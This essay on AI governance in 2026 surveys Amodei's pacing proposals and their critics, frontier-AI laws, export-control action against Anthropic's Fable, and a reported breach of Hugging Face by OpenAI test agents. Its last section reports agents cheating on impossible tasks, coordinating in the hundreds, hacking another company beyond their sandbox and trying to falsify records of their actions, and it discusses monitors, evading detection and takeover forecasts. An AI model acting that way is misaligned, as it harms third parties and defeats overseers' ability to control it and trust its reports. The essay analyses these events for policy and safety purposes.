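Suppose a government needs 18 months to pass a law and that some measure of AI's ability doubles every year. By the time the law takes effect, that measure will have nearly tripled. If it doubles every two months instead, it will have grown 512-fold. Both curves are smooth, and on both, dangerous behaviour could appear in a mild form first. But on the steeper curve, the government would still be debating the mild form when the severe one arrived. A smooth curve therefore gives people time to react only if it isn't too steep, and the Everest comparison does not show how steep AI's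 curve is.

The group also uses the early days of COVID-19 to argue against waiting for certainty. In March 2020, some people extrapolated from the growth in cases, while others thought a global disaster was too speculative to act on. The group admits that a critic could instead cite a scare that came to nothing, such as the Halley's Comet scare of 1910. It asks only that people not treat uncertainty as safety. This advice is sensible, but Narayanan and Kapoor mostly follow it already, since they want research to find out whether the risk is real. The group considers them about 75% allies.

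### Why Amodei wants to slow down

Amodei is worried mainly about speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thought that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe, and that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, which could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast can be checked by September 2027.

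In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026), the co-founder thinks that safety work lags partly because it could not start properly until recently. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone effectively or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much better subjects, but they also speed up the research that makes AI stronger, and commercial competition pushes companies to use them for that. He believes an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He would spend it on alignment, understanding what happens inside models, better testing and what he calls "operational excellence".

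Governments are slower still. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

Amodei's plan works only if lessons from today's models carry over to much stronger ones, and his comparison with bacteria casts doubt on that. If researchers could learn little from the models of 2023 about those of 2026, they may learn little from the models of 2026 about superintelligence. He could reply that today's models already plan, cheat and cooperate, so they are at least the right kind of thing to study. That is plausible, but he would still be hoping that the research turns out that way.

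The September essay proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic governments would help the companies agree on limits, and the United States would seek an agreement with China. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026), a Spanish-language report, summarises its five principles:

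- Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators get roughly the access that an employee has, much as bank supervisors do.
- Companies wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.
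- Regulators block models that pass certain thresholds of ability unless safety has improved to match.

These rules would cover models that a company never sells, which the market and most product regulators can't reach. The last principle is the weak point because the essay doesn't specify the thresholds.

Anthropic has also acted on its own. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and will try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on stronger ones, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

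### Why he opposes a general pause

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects enormous benefits from it, especially in medicine, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice", because he thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

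In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei says AI can be built safely but doesn't explain why he thinks so, or why he would find out in time if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included China. If rivalry is the real obstacle to pausing, a pause that everyone observed would remove it. If Amodei would still say no, his case against pausing rests entirely on AI's benefits and his confidence in its safety, and he ought to defend that confidence in more detail.

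The AI Futures Project thinks the plan is too weak. Eli Lifland estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. The group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the group would have America resume, but only as fast as it had to.

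Lifland also estimated how much time Amodei's measures would gain. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue meanwhile. These figures come from the group's own model and are very uncertain. But even if they are several times too low, the voluntary steps would fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

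Neither plan has much support from the governments it depends on. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026) quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called the September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had made that reply easy by offering cooperation while demanding tighter controls on chips. US Representative Greg Casar said that slowing down was not enough and that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Common Dreams, 2026).

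### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain so much influence over their regulator that its rules protect them from competitors. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column that sides with Sacks, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never let a new major airline into the American market.

Sacks thinks Amodei's law would do the same for AI. Audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", he wrote, but they would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for themselves (VandeHei and Allen, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). In September he had also objected that METR, the evaluator Amodei suggested, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and that the companies wanted an approval process to replace liability for their products.

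The November essay answers part of this. Amodei wants the law to apply only to frontier companies, and he says complying with it should not protect anyone from a lawsuit. But a lot of money will depend on which companies count as frontier, and those that already do will lobby over the definition. The exemption for small models may not last either, since safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. If regulators extended the rules to those models, Sacks's complaint about fixed costs would be much stronger. The doubts about METR are easier to address, because a government could choose and pay the evaluators itself.

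Regulatory capture is a good reason to write the law carefully, but not to think AI is safe, because the danger can be real even if a rule enriches Anthropic.

### Warnings from people who profit

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's second essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) points out that nobody outside the company can check the six-week delay, since only Anthropic knew the original date. The company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, listing it among the risks in an October filing. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the essay, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

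In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026), the science writer Philip Ball objects to the whole story that AI could destroy humanity, and he thinks the industry has imposed it on everyone else. He argues that the story flatters the people who tell it, since only a genius could build something so dangerous. Journalists then assume that the builders know best, and ask how likely extinction is without asking where the idea came from.

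Ball is right about expertise, as Gold was about Hubinger's number. But the idea didn't come from the industry. Wiener warned about learning machines in 1960, before chatbots existed, and Russell and the AI Futures Project don't sell them today. Companies also profit from saying their products are safe, so anyone who discounts warnings because of money should discount reassurances too.

Amodei's financial stake weakens his position, but Anthropic's effect on the pace of AI development weakens it more. He says that Anthropic leads a "race to the top", in which good safety practices attract staff and rivals copy them. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so Anthropic contributes to the fast pace it worries about. This makes his promise to stop harder to rely on, because the company has found a reason to continue at every stage so far.

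### AI on the side of the defenders

One of the best replies to these worries is that stronger AI also makes people better at controlling AI. Amodei expects the same systems to be among the best tools against carelessly built or maliciously used AI. AI can look for security flaws, read the logs of thousands of agents, and work as fast as the systems it watches, which no human inspector can do. If oversight improves along with ability, the gap between them need not widen.

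The AI Futures Project accepts this for some dangers but not for misaligned AI. It argues that there is no defence if the defender's AI and the attacker's AI are both misaligned. In the worst ending of its scenario, China and the United States each rely on a misaligned AI for protection against the other, and the two AIs make a deal with each other instead. It concedes that defence might be possible if some AIs were aligned and others weren't.

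So the reply holds up well for criminals, and for a misaligned AI if people have a trustworthy AI strong enough to catch it. It considerably weakens the claim that AI must outrun oversight. But it does not show that people can control much stronger systems, because they would first have to know which of their AIs to trust.

### Learning from early failures

The other good reply is that failures make people change what they do. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (Karnofsky, 2024), Holden Karnofsky warned that a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades. He therefore recommended that companies treat safety rules like software by publishing a rough version, noticing what goes wrong and continuing to revise it.

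Events in 2026 are evidence against the view that companies never learn until it is too late. Within a day of Amodei's September essay, OpenAI had joined Anthropic in promising to admit outside evaluators, and Anthropic later moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Governments learned more slowly. VandeHei and Allen observed that 11 weeks after the essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

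People learned a lot from the break-in at Hugging Face because they noticed it and survived it, whereas Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a failure that stays hidden until it is irreversible. The record so far counts against their confidence that people will fail, since companies have reacted to milder trouble, but it doesn't show that the trouble will stay mild for long enough.

Anyone who calls governance "unproven" should say what would count as proof. Nobody can show in advance that people will control every future machine, just as nobody showed that aircraft were safe before the first flight. It would be fairer to ask developers to show that they can control each generation of AI before they build the next. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed something similar for OpenAI and its rivals in November, but warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned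 AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares would still object that developers get only one try with the first generation too strong to stop.

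## Whether existing laws and company commitments can restrain frontier AI

If developers had to show that they could control one generation of AI before building the next, somebody would have to check their work and stop them if it wasn't good enough. By December 2026, the European Union, several American states and the US federal government all had some power over the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The developers had also made promises of their own. How well any of this works depends on five questions about whoever is supposed to do the restraining:

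- Can it see what is happening inside a company, including with models that the company hasn't released?
- Can it understand what it sees well enough to tell a dangerous model from a safe one?
- Can it act before the damage happens?
- Can it make a company obey when obeying is expensive?
- Can it reach every developer that matters, including foreign ones?

A regulator with full access to information but no power to give orders can only report what it finds. If it can give orders, but only within its own country, its restrictions may let foreign companies take the lead.

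People who say that AI governance is working may mean that a rule exists, that it is enforced, or that it prevents harm. A speed limit exists once the council puts up a sign. The police enforce it when they fine drivers, and it prevents harm if fewer people then die on the road. In arguments about AI, people often treat the existence of a rule as evidence that it prevents harm.

### Laws in Europe and three American states

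The EU's AI Act gives a regulator the strongest formal powers. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) computing operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself and restrict its sale in Europe. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

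California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, which states the dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when they find them. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and not punish employees who raise safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. No other state required this when the governor signed the bill, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

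The state laws mainly give governments information about frontier AI. How much governments learn depends on the laws' definitions, and California's are narrow. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but not if it does so in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. An agent that escaped and hacked another company without hurting anyone might therefore fall outside both definitions, even though regulators would want to know about such a warning sign.

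The laws are weaker at making companies obey. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, as does the RAISE Act for a first violation. A company that just reaches the $500 million revenue threshold earns $1 million in about 18 hours, and the leading developers earn it much faster. The maximum European fine is 3% of annual revenue, or about 11 days' worth. That would concern a board, but a company that thought it was about to win the race to superintelligence might still pay it. The European Commission's power to keep a model out of the European market is a more serious threat.

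The European law also applies to foreign developers that want European customers, as nearly all do. But it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue this exemption prevents the Commission from regulating the test environments from which models escaped in the summer of 2026. If they are right, the strongest AI law in force has a gap at the stage that most worries Amodei and the AI Futures Project, when a company is using a powerful model it hasn't yet sold.

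Most of these laws have not yet been enforced. Two of the three state laws were not in force by early December 2026, and the Commission was reportedly still preparing to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### A voluntary framework with a classified threshold

The US Congress had passed no comparable law. In the summer of 2026, the law firm Paul, Weiss reviewed the federal rules for its clients and found executive orders and export controls but "no overarching set of federal regulations".

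The main executive order is number 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June. It tells several departments to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are powerful enough to qualify.

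That benchmark measures only a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. That focus made sense because the administration was reacting to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. But a model could be mediocre at hacking and very good at deceiving its developers or designing its own successor, and the benchmark would not detect either ability. The 30 days also count back from a release, so a company could use a model for its own research for months before the government saw it.

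The order expressly rules out using this section to create compulsory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system anyway without authority from an existing or new statute. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more hopeful. It argues that a compulsory system would need a government benchmark for detecting when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that the order builds one. This is an advance in understanding because a government with its own tests doesn't have to rely on a company's claims about what a model can do.

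Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August, and the White House decided to keep it secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that it is reasonable to review such models before release and to keep some of the tests classified. But for decades the US government has published the thresholds at which its export rules apply, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. De Mooy thinks it should likewise tell AI developers when they face a review. In October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

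Governance capacity means proven ability, so the successes of a secret review can't be counted toward it. The NSA might have found a serious flaw in every model it examined and insisted on repairs, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

### Nineteen days without Fable

The best evidence that a government can act quickly is a letter the Commerce Department sent Anthropic on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. The department told Anthropic to deny two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Anthropic had released Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, to the public only days earlier. It switched both models off for all users because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones in real time, according to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

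The order came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Steptoe, another law firm, the method got the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic built a filter to block the method, and the Commerce Department's AI laboratory tested the filter. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

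Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* that the letter ending the controls set conditions. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for these and future models, and to report any malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

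This is the strongest single piece of evidence for step 2 of the obsolescence argument, that humans can now govern AI. Someone found a flaw, the government acted within days of the model's release, a leading company gave up its best product, and less than three weeks later the flaw had a fix. Complaints about the action also suggest that the government has real power over AI. At a G7 lunch in June, President Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch".

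OpenAI also complied when the White House asked it later in June to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the government, though Altman called the request "bad news". Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. The administration allowed a broad release about two weeks later.

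The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a liberal opponent of the administration, but its account of the incentives is convincing. That account implies that the government can compel more than its official powers suggest. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

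### Whether the switch would work again

The letter's legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners.

The Commerce Department also had to treat using the model as an export. American law counts releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But someone who uses Fable only sends questions and receives answers, without seeing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Commerce could reply that rivals can train their own models on those answers, so access gives away the technology bit by bit. The essay finds this doubtful, because the export rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people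 can, with a lot of effort, work backwards from the program to something like its source code.

A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. If judges accepted this kind of challenge, the government would lose the fastest tool it has used so far and have to ask Congress for another.

The government's motives were also in doubt. In March, after a dispute over the use of Anthropic's AI in warfare, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had worked in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing, an arbitrary system that acts after the fact, though it says governments should be able to block unsafe releases. Sacks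 also objected, warning in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that America departs from its strategy of favouring innovation "at our peril".

When a government uses its power over AI companies arbitrarily, it treats them unfairly and also creates a safety problem. A developer that expects officials to use bad news against it has a reason to withhold that news, so the government learns less. The government may also be slower to act against a company it likes than against one it dislikes.

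The episode also tested only whether a company would obey a government, not whether a model would obey its company. Fable ran on servers Anthropic controlled, and it did nothing to stay on. The order gave Commerce no control over what Anthropic's American staff did with the models inside the company, because an export licence governs who may receive a technology, not what its owner does with it at home. So the withdrawal is good evidence about today's products but very little evidence for step 3, which is about much stronger systems.

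### Models that nobody can switch off

Anthropic could withdraw Fable because it had kept the weights to itself. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer of an open model loses control once the weights are public, and that export controls can help only if they apply at the right points. Paul, Weiss similarly warns its clients that action after a release will not always succeed, particularly with open models.

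On 16 July, about two weeks after Fable came back, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, and Moonshot promised to publish the full weights by 27 July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. One leaderboard doesn't show that the models are equally capable, and American government evaluators had judged other leading Chinese models to be six to eight months behind the best American ones. If the gap is roughly that size, an American order to withdraw a dangerous model would delay access to a comparable one by only some months, as Kapoor and Narayanan argued about restrictions in general.

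Defenders could use those months to repair the flaws that the model is good at finding. A delay is much less useful for a model that might escape human control altogether, unless people learn how to control it in the meantime.

The same problem limits the European law, because somebody has to restrain an open model before its weights are released. In Moonshot's case, China's government is the only one well placed to do that.

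### Agreements in Washington and Paris

On 29 September, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to adopt four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

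On paper, this includes some things the laws miss. The monitoring applies during training as well as after release, and it extends to alignment, which the NSA's benchmark doesn't cover. The companies also agreed to make sure their models don't break into other systems in unintended ways.

The accord has no penalties, however, and it doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he planned a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, according to an earlier version of the Associated Press story. A company that broke the accord would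 risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. That displeasure can be expensive, as Anthropic had learned in June, but its causes are hard to predict.

Letting AI companies choose their auditors can affect what gets examined and how it is judged. When METR investigated OpenAI's breach in August, OpenAI gave it more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, much better access than outsiders usually get, but the agreed scope left out whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. METR also acknowledged that worry about whether developers would invite it back had influenced some of its judgments while drafting, though it stood by its main conclusions. METR was unusually candid about this, and a less candid auditor would have the same incentive without disclosing it. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) concludes that evaluators need a remit that includes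 the company's decisions, and access that continues after an unwelcome finding.

*AI's risks are no reason for panic*, by Bloomberg's editors in The Korea Times, makes the best case for the accord. The editors blame the summer's incidents mostly on lapses that known security methods can reduce, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. If so, an agreement to use those methods and let outsiders check them targets the right problem. The editors also approve of the principle that AI companies are responsible for the harm they cause.

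The managing director for US policy at LawAI, a research group on AI law, says that voluntary reports from companies "have proven insufficient", and wants compulsory reporting of incidents and a power to investigate them. Bloomberg's editors are less critical, calling the accord "a useful start", but they also want Congress to require companies to disclose dangerous abilities and safety incidents, though confidentially. The accord itself says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law. Several bills in Congress would do something similar, including the FRONTIER Act, whose requirement for independent verification OpenAI supports. None had become law by early December.

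The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, had more government signatories but weaker commitments. According to The Next Web, six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared warnings are useful because a flaw in one company's model may well exist in another's, but an agreement that neither of the leading AI countries has signed can't stop a race between them.

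### Rules that companies write for themselves

Much of what governments ask for depends on a company's own safety framework. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, many leading developers promised to publish such frameworks. A typical framework sets thresholds for a model's capabilities. If tests show that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company must add particular safeguards before releasing it.

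A company is better placed than any government to see what its models do, understand it and act in time. It has the training records and the people who built the system, and it can stop a release in an afternoon. Companies have sometimes held back models to their own disadvantage. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from the general public because of its skill at finding security flaws. On 28 September, the day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Both companies were under pressure from the government and the public by then, but even a rule that works only under pressure restrains a company while the pressure lasts.

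It is unclear whether a company can bind itself. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy's best-known promise was to pause training more powerful models if the company's safeguards were not ready for them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors were doing.

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful company might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also thought that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments. The argument is reasonable, though limited, and the employees who signed the July letter made much the same argument about competitive pressure. Dropping a promise you no longer expect to keep also has some merit, since other people may be relying on it.

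Critics saw Anthropic as abandoning its promise just as keeping it was about to require a sacrifice. The Center for AI Safety organised a statement in November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the change was one of the complaints behind it. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they can't all have wanted Anthropic to pause, but they could all object that it warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it.

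The critics have the stronger argument, even if Anthropic reasoned honestly. A promise to stop is not useful if it lapses whenever competitors keep going, because competition is what makes stopping hard. Anthropic's reasoning, if correct, supports rules that bind every developer at once, which no company can make by itself.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but also lets it change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So the state can punish a company for breaking its commitments but not for weakening them. The duty to publish still helps, because employees, customers and critics can see what a company has given up and ask why.

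### What 24 governments have in place

A few dramatic cases may give the wrong impression of how well governments are doing overall. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assesses the preparations of 24 countries. Researchers from China and Cambridge led the work, and contributors included AI developers such as Alibaba and Tencent.

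The researchers used each country's public record to answer 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an authority had suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since the start of 2024. They sorted the questions under 22 headings and graded each country under each heading as S (the highest), A, B, C or D. Each grade had its own required conditions, so a country could not earn a good one through easy answers alone. To get an A for incident reporting, for example, a country needed an official channel for reports, a legal duty to use it, and a published record of having handled a real case.

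The method therefore separates a rule that exists from a rule that somebody has used, which many surveys of AI policy fail to do. The researchers counted an A or an S as a "relatively stable" arrangement. These are some of the results, as of 31 August 2026:

| What the government can do | Countries with an A or S, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Set and update standards | 16 |
| Identify and monitor risks | 16 |
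| Take part in international bodies and shared testing | 14 |
| Exchange warnings and hold joint exercises across borders | 7 |
| Register AI systems and audit what they do | 6 |
| Collect and share reports of incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Limit or withdraw systems in use | 5 |

Governments are much better at writing standards and monitoring for problems than at intervening. Only about a fifth of them could show working controls over deployed systems, the ability they would need most if they began to lose control of a model.

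These numbers could be too pessimistic. The researchers used only public information and warn that a country may have arrangements they didn't find. They excluded general computer security and data protection laws that don't explicitly mention AI, though these can still stop a company from doing something dangerous. They also gave every country in the sample equal weight, but whether Ethiopia can suspend a frontier model matters much less than whether the United States or China can, because the leading developers are in those two countries.

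The numbers may be too generous in another way, because decisions by data protection and consumer authorities about particular AI products count as regulatory action. A country could therefore get credit for restricting a chatbot that mishandled personal data, even though this shows little about whether its officials could recognise a model that was deceiving its developers. The assessment also does not cover military AI.

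It also doesn't measure whether any of these arrangements made people safer. A monitor run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, counted about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in the world's media in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than that in the first eight months of 2026. The World Internet Conference cautions against reading this rise as a sign that governance is failing. Journalists may be reporting more of what happens, and far more people are using AI. Incidents could also rise under a good law if they would have risen faster without it.

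The withdrawal of Fable presents the same difficulty on a small scale. Anthropic's filter blocks the trick that Amazon's researchers found, so the intervention fixed one weakness. But the company said it was "probably impossible" to make any model completely resistant to such tricks, and nobody knows how many attacks, if any, the 19-day shutdown prevented.

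## What the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face showed about human control

In July 2026, AI agents got out of an OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which more than 18 million developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had directed the agents to do this. The breach is easier to judge than the withdrawal of Fable, because the harm happened and both companies published accounts of it, whereas nobody can say how much harm the withdrawal prevented.

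### From the first warning to the last shutdown

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit flaws in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, and they investigated at OpenAI's invitation.

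Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. Wijk and colleagues explain that the agents then attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a program would score those answers, in case it rejected answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved any score.

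OpenAI's accounts give these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff on call advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Another alert leads staff to discover that agents have taken over an internal system |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests after making repairs |
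| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI gets a further alert, connects it to the break-in and says so publicly |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last running version of the research model |

Hugging Face noticed the intruder first. It relied heavily on its own AI-based defences to do so, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, and it reported the break-in to the FBI. OpenAI got in touch the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had affected its data, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

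The damage was modest. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers, but did not affect its customers' data. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The investigators don't know why the runs ended. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had carried out the attack.

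This was an unusual loss of control. Nothing suggests that OpenAI would have had trouble stopping the agents on 11 July if it had known what they were doing. OpenAI had a working off switch but did not know that it should use it, which is the failure Wiener had warned of.

### The case for negligence

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks that "very basic engineering practices" would have prevented the breach. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) count 64 days between the first warning and the last shutdown, and describe that period as a series of conventional corporate failures. They see no evidence that these agents were uncontrollable. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its training methods could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

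OpenAI's findings support these critics. The company monitors the written reasoning of many of its models, but not during these tests. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software it adds to its public products can make the models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure.

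These results may overstate the precautions' effectiveness, because OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitoring during the investigation. Even a hundredfold reduction, applied evenly, would have left seven of the 700 attackers. But staff could have stopped the test in June without any new technology.

Some critics also object to the language people use about the agents. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, complains that a popular account of "agent civilizations", with its sacrifices and brave comrades, distracts readers from what people at OpenAI did wrong. Petra Molnar, a lawyer at York University, told The Indian Express that companies engage in "responsibility laundering" when they describe AI as autonomous if the harm is spectacular and as a mere tool if it is mundane.

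Calling an agent "rogue" can make a company look like a bystander, but changing the language doesn't settle how dangerous the agents are. However the breach is described, software designed to score well on a test found a way to attack another company, and its makers had not foreseen it.

### The case for alarm

Writing for herself, Cotra expressed much more worry than the report she had co-written did. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent altering a test so that it would pass. In July, hundreds of agents cooperated for days, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Some also tried to falsify the records of their actions. Cotra felt that this was more than halfway from the earlier cases to a full AI takeover.

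She expects that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep running secretly inside an AI company. They might then weaken the systems meant to detect them and influence the training of later models, while the company handed over more and more of its work. Her six-month forecast covers only the ability to keep running secretly, not a takeover.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes a similar view in The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026): "We're not there yet, but that's the trajectory we're on." OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot".

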